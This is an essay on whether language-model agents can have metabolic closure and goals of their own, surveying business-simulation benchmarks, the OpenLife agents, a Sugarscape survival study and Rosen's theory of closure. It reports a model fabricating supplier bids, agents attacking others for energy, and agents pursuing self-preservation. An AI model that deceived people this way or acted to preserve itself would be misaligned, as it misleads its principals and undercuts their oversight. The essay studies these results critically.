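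The next version, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates a year of business and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each model's score is its average final balance over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days' fees. It also pays $100 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) it writes. The summary gives 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, so if the charge applies to all of them, an agent pays $6,000 to $10,000 a year for its output, compared with $730 in daily fees.

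Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) gave a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, which fabricated supplier bids during the test. That average is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates a skilled human strategy could make. TechFeed reports that in a separate contest between agents in one location, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400 and Claude Opus 5 ended with only about $7,000.

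So current agents can run a profitable simulated business for a year, and the business lasts only if the agent pays its fees. But bankruptcy ends only one run of the test and leaves the model unchanged, and the testers can start another run with a new $500. The token charge is also simulated, and real money from elsewhere pays for the computing. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending at several sites, argues that a final balance alone reveals little about why an agent succeeded. The balance reveals even less about whether the agent had anything at stake.

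### Earnings with real money

Real customers have been harder to profit from. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes a warning from its instructions: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Claude was careless despite this warning, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave a discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up nearly all of its customers.

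*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a second phase of the experiment, in which the shopkeeper, despite its earlier losses, got newer models, better tools and additional machines in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that required the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals, and neither of Anthropic's accounts describes the shop paying for the computing that ran the model. If an agent's sponsors respond to its losses by upgrading it, its survival does not depend on its success, even if it has been instructed that it can go bankrupt.

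Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, came closer to imposing real dependence. They ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent kept its memory between sessions and could rewrite its own instructions. Every model call reduced the agent's budget, and the researchers treated an empty budget as "operational death". They started with a fixed balance of $600 and the rule that an agent would run until the money was gone.

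No agent earned enough to keep itself running. From 9 May 2026, the researchers supported all six with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays by the agent called sami. The researchers describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own. Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall both to the agents, which were worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, and to the internet, which offers software few ways to earn money. They do not claim that the agents have closure or are autopoietic.

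Even before the allowance, an agent's survival depended more on how slowly it spent money than on how much it earned. $600 lasts 20 days at $30 a day and 40 days at $15 a day, though an agent still needs income to avoid running out eventually. One agent used up most of its daily budget because it woke every five minutes, found nothing to do and went back to sleep. The researchers solved this by lengthening the interval, and later let agents set it themselves.

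Two self-published accounts, neither independently checked, also suggest that income falls short of running costs. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife under the agent's name, gives a budget of $30 a day and income of $50 from a single contract. Both figures differ from the researchers' account of the budget and first income. The total spent is also exactly 79 times $30, so it may be the agent's allowance rather than its actual costs. Even so, the reported income is about 2% of the reported spending.

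The other account is Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*. The company gave an agent $350, a phone app to sell, and unlimited use of the model for 24 hours. The agent brought in no new revenue and finished with $250.50, and the company puts the overall loss at $447. The agent spent $99.50 on people to test the app and offered them an incentive to buy it. If they had bought it, the sales would have counted as revenue even though the agent was paying the buyers.

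### A small model with an energy budget

An experimenter can also impose a limit directly, without customers or money. Li's 2026 preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization*, which has not been peer reviewed, gives a finite energy budget to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Each token the model generates uses up some of this energy. The amount depends on an approximation to variational free energy, a quantity from Friston's theory that roughly measures how badly a system's expectations fit what it encounters. The model's input text includes reports of its remaining energy, much as an animal learns about the state of its body through hunger.

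Across seven experiments, *Metabolic Self-Organization* reports these main results:

- With feedback, the model lasted more than 31 steps before its energy ran out, compared with about 20 without it. Removing the feedback caused collapse within 13 steps.
- The model lasted 20.5 steps when random disturbances drifted gradually from one value to the next, but 8.6 steps when each disturbance was independent of the last.
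- The free-energy measure had a floor at about 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits.
- With feedback, the measure hardly varied with the remaining energy. The slope relating the two was 0.0004, against 0.0043 without feedback, which Li interprets as constant frugality.

Li concludes that vulnerability can give rise to agency "grounded in thermodynamic reality". The results support the narrower claim that text about a budget can change how quickly a small model uses it up. Even this claim needs a further control, because removing the feedback also changes the length and form of the input. Li could instead keep the reports but take their numbers from a different run, so that they looked the same but carried no information about the model's actual budget. If the model then lasted just as long, the information about energy would not explain its survival. This is the scrambling test from Kolchinsky and Wolpert's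 viability measure.

Even a positive result would be about a number that the experimenter subtracts from. The computer draws electricity from the wall whatever the number is, and the model's parameters remain intact after a collapse. A run also lasts only about 30 steps, and results from a model of this size may not hold for larger ones.

### Self-preserving behaviour without a stake

Masumori had earlier looked for self-preserving behaviour in a simulation that involved no money. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. They used language models to control the agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and each food source supplied 50. Agents could share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The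 researchers did not instruct the agents to survive, but did tell them that they would die if their energy fell below zero.

In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food available. In another, an agent had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, and the only route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly. The table gives results for six of the eight models.

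| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

All six went for the treasure every time the route was safe. Masumori and Ikegami take the results as evidence of survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human writing. They suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may have reflected a genuine instinct, since it mostly stopped attacking when a single added sentence described it as a player in a simulation game.

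A general survival instinct should show up in both experiments, and for several models it did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always headed into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83% of the two-agent trials. An agent could also avoid the poison without a survival instinct, because it has to stay alive to collect the treasure. The samples were also small. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time, by a standard exact test.

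The added sentence is most useful for separating behaviour from dependence, because it changed what GPT-4o did but not what would happen to GPT-4o. With or without the sentence, an agent that ran out of energy disappeared from the grid, and the model behind it went on serving other users. An agent can therefore behave as if its life were at stake when it is not. Conversely, a program that really would stop at a zero balance might spend its last dollars as carelessly as Anthropic's shopkeeper did.

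OpenLife's agents are harder to interpret because they did have a budget to lose, at least nominally. They saved, waited and changed strategy as funds fell. But Masumori and colleagues had removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. Spontaneous activity rose steeply afterwards. The researchers say they cannot cleanly separate what emerged from the effects of this change in wording.

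### Restoring a program from a copy

An automaton stops when its balance reaches zero, but a creator with its files and a few dollars could probably resume it where it left off. The language model, which is most of what produces its decisions, is unaffected because the automaton rents it from a company that has other customers. The parts specific to this automaton are its starting instruction, its notes and history, the changes it has made to its code, and the key to its wallet, all of which are files. Conway Research's description mentions a tool that keeps earlier versions of the code and a command that lets the creator add money, and it does not mention erasing anything when the balance reaches zero.

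The mere possibility of copying a system does not make it any less precarious. If a chemist could record every molecule of a bacterium and build another from the record, the first bacterium would still fall apart without food. Restoration is nevertheless a useful test, because it shows whether a system's parts can outlast its activity. An automaton's files, like the circuits of Nave's control centre, can survive a month without activity if someone looks after the disk, whereas a starved bacterium breaks down.

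A designer could make a program fail this test by keeping its notes only in working memory, with no backup, and having the host cut the power when the program's balance reached zero. The program's history would then be permanently lost, and its continued existence would depend entirely on earning enough. But its notes, like the cache of a running model, would have lasted only because the host's circuits preserved them.

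### Five questions for each case

The table compares each case with a bacterium on five questions. The answers for Automaton describe its design because nobody has published verified results.

| Case | Does its own conduct bring in the income? | Does an empty balance end it? | Can someone restore it from a copy? | Can a sponsor refill the balance? | Does the income rebuild its working parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
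| Automaton | It is meant to | It stops | Yes, from its files | Yes, with a built-in command | Not its hardware, though it can edit its code |
| Vending-Bench 2 agent | Yes, in simulation | It ends that run | Yes | Testers can start a new run | No |
| Project Vend shopkeeper | Partly, with human help | In its instructions, but losses brought an upgrade | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenLife agent | Hardly, with one $5 sale | By the original rule | Yes, from its files | Yes, and the researchers did | Not its hardware, though it rewrites its files |
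| Li's model | No, it can only spend more slowly | It ends that run | Yes | Yes, by changing a number | No |
| Sugarscape agent | Yes, as simulated food | It disappears from the grid | Yes | Yes, by changing a number | No |
| Bacterium in a pond | Yes | Yes, it starves | No, once it has broken down | Yes, if someone adds sugar in time | Yes |

Programs can have sponsors, but so can organisms, since anyone can feed a bacterium. A sponsor makes survival less dependent on success only if it actually steps in. Once OpenLife's agents had an allowance, an agent that earned nothing could carry on as well as one that sold a book, so information about what customers wanted had almost no value for its survival.

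Dependence on success is therefore the half of the criterion that software can meet. An automaton would meet it if its creator let the money run out and nobody kept the files, and neither requires new technology. The trials with real money have not yet produced a clear case, because none showed an agent paying for its own computing and the sponsors kept unprofitable agents going. That could change if agents earned more or sponsors stopped supporting the unprofitable ones.

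None of the programs meets the other half, metabolic closure, and higher earnings would not help. An automaton that made a thousand dollars a day could rent faster servers, but it would play no greater part in building them. It does spend some of its income on model calls to rewrite its own code, which matters if code counts as one of the parts it has to rebuild, but others make its hardware. In a project update, Sigil reported buying more servers for the service that automatons run on.

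## Can a computer program be closed in the required sense?

A program that rewrites its own code does rebuild something, even though people build its servers. To decide whether such a program could be closed, we have to distinguish calculating how a closed system behaves from being closed. A program might do the first without the second. A program that simulates a storm produces no wind, for example, although one that computes chess moves does play chess.

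Robert Rosen argued that no computer program can even model closure. If he was right, the exclusion argument has a short proof, because a program can hardly be closed if it cannot model closure.

### Rosen's circle of maps

Rosen modeled an organism as a metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system. It consists of maps, or rules that turn an input into an output. In the equation b = f(a), the output b depends on both the input a and the map f. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's terms and called the input a the material cause of b and the map f its efficient cause. An enzyme is an efficient cause in this sense, so an efficient cause is similar to a constraint.

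Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write the model as three equations:

| Map | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | f(A) = B | Turns nutrients, A, into the cell's network of chemical products, B |
| Repair | Φ(B) = f | Uses those products to renew the metabolism map |
| Replication | B(f) = Φ | Renews the repair map |

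Physicists cannot explain why a basic law f holds, but Rosen thought that biologists must explain where an organism's f comes from. The repair map Φ makes f, but then something must make Φ, and something else must make that, without end. Rosen stopped the regress by letting the products, B, serve as the map that makes Φ. Each map is then the output of another, which is what he meant by closure to efficient causation.

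*Earth's Complexity Is Non-Computable* uses currying to explain the odd step in which a collection of substances acts as a map. Currying is a programming technique that turns a function of two inputs into a function of one input that returns another function. Multiplication, for instance, takes two numbers, but supplying it with a 3 gives the function "triple". Replication also takes two inputs, B and f. Supplying B leaves a map that turns f into Φ, and Rosen's diagram puts that map in the same place as B.

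The step is mathematically acceptable but hard to identify in a cell. *The cell as a realization of the (M, R) system* calls attempts to describe a cell in these terms "notoriously problematic". Mossio and colleagues associate Φ with nucleic acids such as DNA. They object that B(f) = Φ seems to imply that a cell makes nucleic acids out of enzymes, when it only uses enzymes to make them.

### Computing the circle

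As Mossio and colleagues reconstruct it, Rosen's argument against computability starts from the claim that a computable model must divide a system into separate elements. If the same element occurs twice, as a product and then as a map, the model must represent the two occurrences as physically distinct states. Each new state then needs a cause, which restarts the regress that the circle was supposed to stop. Rosen also required a computation to finish and produce an answer, which an endless regress never does.

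Mossio and colleagues answered with an explicit solution. They used the lambda calculus, a notation in which the same expression can be a function, an input or an output, and which can express anything a computer can compute. Writing f A for "f applied to A", they substituted the first and third equations into the second:

((f A) f)(f A) = f

The unknown f is now on both sides. Let G be the operation that turns any x into ((x A) x)(x A). Solving the equation means finding an f that G leaves unchanged, or a fixed point of G. In ordinary arithmetic, 2 is a fixed point of "halve it and add 1". The lambda calculus contains an operator, Y, that produces a fixed point for any such operation:

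f = Y G

B = f A

Φ = B f

In programming terms, f outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f again. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming". Rosen's proof used a variant in which f outputs both B and Φ, and Mossio and colleagues solved that variant too.

Juan-Carlos Letelier and his co-workers had argued in 2003 that autopoietic systems are a subset of (M,R)-systems and are therefore also non-computable. This mattered to researchers in artificial life because it would mean that three decades of computer models of autopoiesis had modelled something else.

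Some of Rosen's defenders replied that his circle is impredicative, meaning that it defines a thing by referring to a collection that includes the thing, and that nothing impredicative is computable. Mossio and colleagues argue that the circle is recursive rather than impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway, including one that programmers have used to design languages. Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, who had made the defenders' objection, later withdrew the general claim that impredicative definitions cannot be computed.

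The reply about halting is more serious. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, point out that the programs in the 2009 solution loop forever. They argue that if every computation has to halt, the solution fails and Rosen was right. They add that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, so nobody could guarantee closure for an arbitrary system of this kind.

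Mossio and colleagues had anticipated the point and granted that Rosen's proof might be correct for computations that always halt. But the standard theory of computation includes programs that run for ever, and without them it would have no universal machine, the one that can run every program. Requiring programs to halt also seems wrong for this subject, because a living cell doesn't deliver a final answer either, and a computer can simulate an endless process for as long as anyone likes, one finite step at a time. The lack of a general method does not stop anyone from checking a particular system.

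Rubin and colleagues also say that the 2009 equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme. They make a similar complaint, which they credit to Aloisius Louie, against Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho, who had criticised Rosen's proof on different grounds. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) say the proof depends on two assumptions. One is that analysing a mechanism into parts is the exact inverse of building a model from parts. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, criticises the different assumptions that a model of a living system can ignore time and the material the system is made of. He argues that Rosen's conclusion no longer follows once the model includes time. This objection should trouble defenders of metabolic closure who rely on Rosen, since they usually insist that time and material matter.

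### A closed chemistry on a computer

Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues take a middle position in *Closure to efficient causation, computability and artificial life*. They regard the requirement that an organism make its own catalysts as uncontroversial, but find confusion about the logic Rosen used to argue for this closure. They treat his further claim, that organisms cannot have simulable models, as a separate dispute.

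Two of them also worked on a simulation. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, modelled a small imaginary chemistry with three ingredients from outside, S, T and U:

1. The catalyst STU helps S and T to combine into ST.
2. The catalyst SU helps ST and U to combine into more STU.
3. STU also helps S and U to combine into more SU.

All three products decay, so the system has to keep replacing them. Its reactions produce every catalyst, whereas earlier simulations of metabolism typically took the enzymes as given.

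Whether the system sustained itself depended on how much of the catalyst STU was present at the start. At the lower of two decay rates, it needed at least 0.135 units, and with less than that every concentration fell to zero. At the higher rate, it needed 11.46 units. Once the system was running, Piedrafita and colleagues deleted every form of STU at once, and the remaining chemicals rebuilt it to its previous level. If they increased the decay rates too far, the system collapsed, and returning the rates to their earlier values did not revive it.

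This is good evidence that a computer can calculate the behaviour of a system that makes all its own catalysts. It does not prove that the system captures everything Rosen meant, and it provides little evidence about whole cells. Mossio and colleagues suspect that a full model of life may not be computable, but they attribute this to the turbulent physics inside a cell, not to closure.

Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" to mean that no algorithm fully captures how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, not that nobody can simulate an organism. On that reading, the two sides can agree about what a computer can calculate and still disagree about whether the calculation produces anything closed.

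### Simulation and realisation

Mossio and colleagues concede this point to Rosen. A Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and only the head acts. When a programmer simulates an enzyme, which acts in the cell, it becomes symbols that the head acts on. No machine built so far produces its own head by computing, so the programs f, B and Φ can write one another forever without producing what executes them.

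The same is true of the simulated chemistry. STU is a number, and it "speeds up" a reaction because the solver multiplies by it. If the simulated metabolism collapses, the solver can go on computing zeros as reliably as it computed the earlier values.

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee distinguished a simulation, which represents a process in symbols, from a realisation, a material system that carries it out. In *Artificial life needs a real epistemology* (1995), he attributed the basic controversies in artificial life to the lack of a decidable criterion for separating the two. Elsewhere he asked why life should be restricted to non-symbolic environments. Bedau nevertheless cites him for the view that no computer simulation is literally alive.

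To tell whether a computed version of something is the real thing, it helps to ask whether the definition mentions what the thing is made of or what it physically does. A computed game of chess is a real game because chess is defined by its permitted moves, but a simulated storm is not a storm because it moves no air. Varela's broad notion of organisational closure requires only that processes regenerate one another. It looks more like chess, so the three programs that write one another might have it. Metabolic closure is more like the storm because it requires a physical system to rebuild its working parts, so a program could have it only through what happens in the hardware.

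### Tierra and Avida

Digital organisms are harder to dismiss than a simulated chemistry because they don't represent anything else. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, fills a block of computer memory with short programs. Each one finds its own beginning and end, reserves free memory and copies itself there, instruction by instruction. The system gives the programs turns on the processor, introduces occasional errors, and deletes programs when the memory fills up, usually the oldest first. A line of programs lasts only if its members copy themselves fast enough to offset the deletions.

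Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Some of its descendants were parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. They saved processor time by being short, but could not reproduce without hosts.

In Avida, a later system built on similar principles, programs can also gain extra processor time by performing logical tasks, such as reading two numbers and working out which binary digits they have in common. In an invented example, one program among 1,000 acquires the ability to perform a task that doubles its processor time, so its line copies itself twice while the others copy themselves once. The system deletes programs at random to keep the population at 1,000. On average, the ratio of the new line to the rest doubles each round, rising from 1:999 to 1,024:999 after ten rounds. The new line then makes up about half the population.

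Lineages in both systems therefore depend on success, although the programmers chose what counts as success in Avida. For the purposes of closure, a stored instruction qualifies as a constraint, because it directs the processor and remains the same afterwards. A program in Tierra uses its copying routine to produce another copying routine in its offspring, but nothing it does preserves its own routine. If someone switched off the deletions and random errors, a program that never ran would last as long as the memory chip. So if anything in Tierra is closed, it is the lineage rather than the individual program.

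### A membrane on a grid and a glider

The 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe included a computer model of a system that maintains itself as an individual. A catalyst moves around a grid and joins particles of substrate into links. The links bond into a chain, which can close into a membrane around the catalyst. The membrane lets substrate through but keeps the catalyst in. Links decay from time to time, and new links formed inside the membrane can fill the gaps.

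The membrane keeps the catalyst near the links, and the catalyst supplies links to repair the membrane. But no process in the model produces the catalyst, so even the simulated organisation falls short of Montévil and Mossio's definition. Piedrafita and colleagues' chemical model makes all its catalysts but has no membrane. A programmer could presumably combine the two models, but the result would still be a set of numbers that a processor updates.

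Randall Beer has used an even simpler system, the glider in the Game of Life, as a toy model of autopoiesis. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five cells that are on. At every step two of them go off and two others come on, and after four steps the original shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal.

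The glider persists although the cells that compose it keep changing, and a collision with another pattern can destroy it. Each cell's state depends on the others one step earlier, so in that respect the glider is a circle of processes. But no part of it channels a process while staying unchanged, as an enzyme does. Only the rule of the game does that, and the glider neither makes nor maintains the rule. The glider therefore fails the closure-of-constraints standard for the same reason the water cycle does.

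### Hardware and the laws of physics

Defenders of digital life reply that a bacterium counts as closed even though it does not make or maintain the laws of chemistry. Perhaps the glider depends on the rule of the game, and a program in Tierra on the hardware, in the same way that a cell depends on the laws of physics. Steen Rasmussen, an early researcher in artificial life, argued that a computer could contain a second reality with its own physics, as real to the organisms in it as ours is to us.

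Critics point out that a processor, unlike a law of nature, overheats, corrodes and eventually fails, and someone has to replace it. In Montévil and Mossio's terms it is a constraint, unchanged over the microsecond that an instruction takes but not over twenty years. It therefore needs maintenance, which nothing in Tierra provides.

A defender might instead compare the laws of physics to the instruction set, the specification of what each instruction does. A specification cannot corrode. But the chip then has no counterpart in the comparison, because molecules obey the laws of chemistry without a machine to run them. *Syntactic Autonomy* (Rocha, 1999) describes a related difference, which is that genes can leave protein folding to physical law, whereas computer code depends on basic operations that some device must carry out. A copying routine therefore does nothing unless a processor reads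 it.

Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, raises a further difficulty by asking what a computer-generated organism is. He argues that an abstract pattern of information cannot be alive, because only its copies change and the pattern itself never does. If the organism inhabits a separate virtual world, it is hard to say why Tolkien did not create real hobbits. A program works out far more detail than a novel, but that doesn't make its description true of anything. Olson thinks the most defensible view is that the organism is a physical thing inside the computer, made of metal and silicon.

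That view undermines the analogy, since the hardware would then be the organism's body, which the organism would have to maintain as a bacterium maintains its membrane. But if the organism is not physical, it cannot be metabolically closed, because only a physical system can rebuild physical parts.

The defender's best reply, I think many biologists would recognise, is to compare the hardware with a habitat.

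A pond can dry up, and the bacteria in it neither built it nor repair it. Closed systems always depend on some outside structures, so a program is not disqualified because its hardware decays. The test is whether anything inside the program's own boundary maintains itself. Without its pond, a bacterium still consists of enzymes, ribosomes and a membrane that rebuild one another. Without its hardware, a program consists of patterns of electric charge in memory, and the programs in Tierra copy such patterns but do not maintain their own.

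### What follows for language-model agents

Even if Rosen's theorem is sound, it does not directly exclude language-model agents. The theorem concerns which systems a computer can model, and an agent that runs a shop is not a model of a cell. Simulating a closed chemistry, however accurately, would not make an agent closed either.

Rubin and colleagues consider agents with tools, lasting memory and training from human feedback. They accept that these features introduce circular activity and some self-regulation, but call the results "engineered approximations of closure". They say that information circulates in such systems without regenerating the constraints that make the circulation possible. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, which argues that agency is not computational, likewise says that an organism must keep doing physical work to regenerate and repair its constraints.

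These objections clearly apply to the processor, but an agent's files are a harder case. Suppose an agent depends on three files: a launch script, a testing program and a manual. The script contains instructions for rewriting the testing program, the testing program for rewriting the manual, and the manual for rewriting the script. Disk faults occasionally damage one of the files, and the agent restores it by following the instructions in another.

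Each of the three files is a physical pattern that directs a process and survives it. Each depends on another for its repair, and the repairs use electricity to do a small amount of physical work. If the processor, the disk and the language model are counted as external constraints, the files seem to satisfy Montévil and Mossio's conditions. This challenges premise 4 of the exclusion argument, according to which a system lacks metabolic closure if it does not rebuild the physical parts it needs to run. A defender of the premise has to explain why the processor must count as part of the agent when the pond need not count as part of the bacterium. One possible reason is that the processor carries out every step of every repair, whereas the pond only supplies the bacterium with materials and a place to live.

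The example does little to support the case for artificial agency, though. In an afternoon, a programmer could write three short scripts that restore one another, without any language model. Like Ashkenasy's nine peptides, the scripts would be closed and do nothing else, and hardly anyone would call them an agent.

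## Does a stake in survival give a system goals of its own?

If the three scripts stopped restoring one another, disk faults would eventually destroy them all. Hardly anyone would conclude that the scripts therefore have goals of their own. Yet defenders of metabolic closure argue that because a bacterium would cease to exist if its activity failed, it has norms of its own and can act on its own behalf. Premise 2 of the exclusion argument depends on this connection between survival and norms.

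The connection would not establish Premise 2, though, because the premise says that a system has intrinsic norms *only* if it has metabolic closure. An argument from survival could show at most that closure is one source of norms. Anyone who uses the premise against software must also rule out other sources, especially a history of selection, which in a broad sense includes training.

### From ceasing to exist to acting for a reason

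For a bacterium in a pond with little food, the inference runs as follows:

1. If the bacterium's swimming fails, the bacterium ceases to exist.
2. So the failure is bad for the bacterium.
3. So when the bacterium swims towards sugar, it acts for a reason of its own.

Biology supports the claim that a bacterium dies if it cannot feed. Calling this bad for the bacterium is an evaluation, and saying that the bacterium acts for a reason is a claim about what explains its behaviour. Neither follows from the first claim without further argument. A candle flame similarly goes out if combustion fails, but few people would say that a draught is bad for the flame or that the flame melts wax for a reason.

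Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the flame doesn't preserve the conditions it depends on. It uses up its fuel as fast as it can, and so hastens its own end. They contrast it with the autogen, a theoretical model of a very simple self-maintaining chemical system. In an autogen, several catalysts speed up one another's production, and the same reactions yield molecules that assemble into a container around them. The container holds the catalysts together, and the catalysts rebuild the container after damage. Either process alone would run until it exhausted its materials, but each limits the other, so the autogen's activity preserves the conditions it needs to resume. Hamidi and Deacon say that an autogen therefore produces its own norms, because it can succeed or fail at persisting.

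Closure also lets us say which part has failed. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define biological functions for systems that are closed and differentiated, meaning that their parts contribute to the upkeep of the whole in different ways. A heart contributes by pumping blood, so a heart with a leaking valve works badly even while its owner survives. A flame has no parts that could work badly while the others worked well.

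Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, replies that none of this turns a fact about survival into a norm. If the sun did not warm the sea, there would be no rain, but it does not follow that the sun ought to warm the sea. The parts of a closed system depend on one another instead of on something outside, which is an important difference in how the causes are arranged, but they are still only causes. Corti also discusses the philosopher Justin Garson's argument that a panic attack can be organisationally closed. Fear makes the heart race, for instance, and the racing heart increases the fear. The attack would end if the heart slowed, yet nobody thinks that the heart ought to keep racing for the sake of the attack.

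A defender could add that the continued existence of living things is good. That would justify the inference, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from closure. Corti suggests that theorists might do better to stipulate that a norm is whatever a closed system needs to persist, and to justify this definition by how much it explains. This is a respectable way to do biology, but it weakens the case against software, since other theorists can stipulate a different definition and defend it in the same way.

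The word "norm" can also mean either a standard of proper function or something the organism itself values. *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity* (2023) describes a dispute over whether a state counts as a disease only if the organism itself disvalues it, as the philosopher Georges Canguilhem held. After a vasectomy, for example, a man may be glad that his sperm ducts no longer do what they evolved to do. Closure might provide a standard by which a bacterium's pump can malfunction. Calling that malfunction "bad for" the bacterium suggests that the bacterium disvalues it, which the standard does not establish.

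Even if starving really is bad for the bacterium, it does not follow that the bacterium swims for a reason. Frost is bad for a tomato plant, but the plant does not act on that fact. To act for a reason, the bacterium must swim because swimming serves some end of its own. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami doubt that closure can establish this. In their example, Sid climbs a hill because he wants to. If the organisation of his brain and body is sufficient to produce the climb, it is unclear what his wanting to climb adds. They propose that behaviour directed at an end must differ from other behaviour in a way that is measurable, at least in principle, and that the difference must not come from a bodily process that already has a complete explanation of its own.

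The autogen fails this test because chemistry fully specifies what it does. Froese and colleagues also object that an autogen tends to become inert unless something disturbs it, whereas an organism behaves flexibly. They suggest that purposes show up as extra unpredictability in the body, although they call the details speculative.

Their test may be too strict, since many philosophers would say that Sid's wanting is part of the organisation that moves him. But if defenders of closure reject the test, they can't dismiss the shop program's goals by saying that its circuits fully explain what it does. If they accept it, closure doesn't show that a bacterium acts for an end, because closure is itself an arrangement of causes.

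### Behaviour that works against survival

Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies too. These look like some of the most purposeful things the animals do, but they would be failures if survival were the standard for everything an organism did.

Artiga and Martínez object to accounts that ground functions in self-maintenance because traits that serve the next generation may do nothing to maintain the organism that has them. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) had already answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that reproductive traits maintain the same organisation across generations. On that view, spawning maintains an organisation that the parent salmon shares with its young.

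This answer explains spawning, but it moves the norm from the fish to its lineage. The dying salmon no longer has a stake of its own in the result, and that stake was what made survival seem relevant to agency. The answer also makes the programs in Tierra harder to ignore, since their lineages persist by copying even though no single program maintains itself. A defender could still insist that salmon lineages, unlike program lineages, rebuild their physical parts. The programs would then be excluded because they lack metabolism, not because nothing persists through what they do.

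*Rethinking Biological Functions* describes another account, by Maley and Piccinini, in which organisms have several biological goals, including survival, development and reproduction. Because reproduction is itself a goal, spawning needs no special treatment. But Maley and Piccinini identify these as goals that populations must pursue to continue existing, so their account also depends on more than the individual.

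Human beings are a harder case for theories that tie agency to self-maintenance, because they can deliberately act against their own survival. A prisoner on hunger strike refuses food until the government meets her demand. She understands what starvation will do to her, and her refusal is as clear a case of action as any. The same is true of soldiers who give their lives for their comrades and people who kill themselves after long reflection. Virenque and Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance, give two possible responses without choosing between them. Either a system's purposes need not be based on its own existence, or every purposeful behaviour ultimately contributes to the existence of some self-determining system.

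The claim that all purposeful behaviour maintains something is hard to test, because a theorist can usually find some system that the behaviour maintains. The prisoner sustains her political movement by continuing her hunger strike and herself by ending it. Both choices would count as successes, so we could no longer use the account to tell what she is trying to do. The theorist could instead call any behaviour that maintains no such system a malfunction. That might be right for some suicides during severe illness, but it is implausible for a hunger strike.

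It seems better to accept that some purposes do not come from self-maintenance. But this means giving up premise 2 as it stands, because the prisoner's standard of success would then have a source other than self-maintenance. A defender could still claim that only a self-maintaining body can develop such purposes. Froese and colleagues quote Jonas's description of self-preservation as the "mother-value of all values", which fits this claim because one value can develop from another without serving it. But even if human values came from self-preservation, it would not follow that values can arise in no other way.

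### Selection as a source of norms

According to the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped ancestral animals leave descendants and the noise did not. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, so it is malfunctioning. Spawning can also have a function even when it kills the fish.

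Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse: a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids such cases by naming particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about results in varied circumstances. Shea also accepts contributions to an organism's persistence as a source of functions, so someone can agree that self-maintenance matters while denying that it is all that matters.

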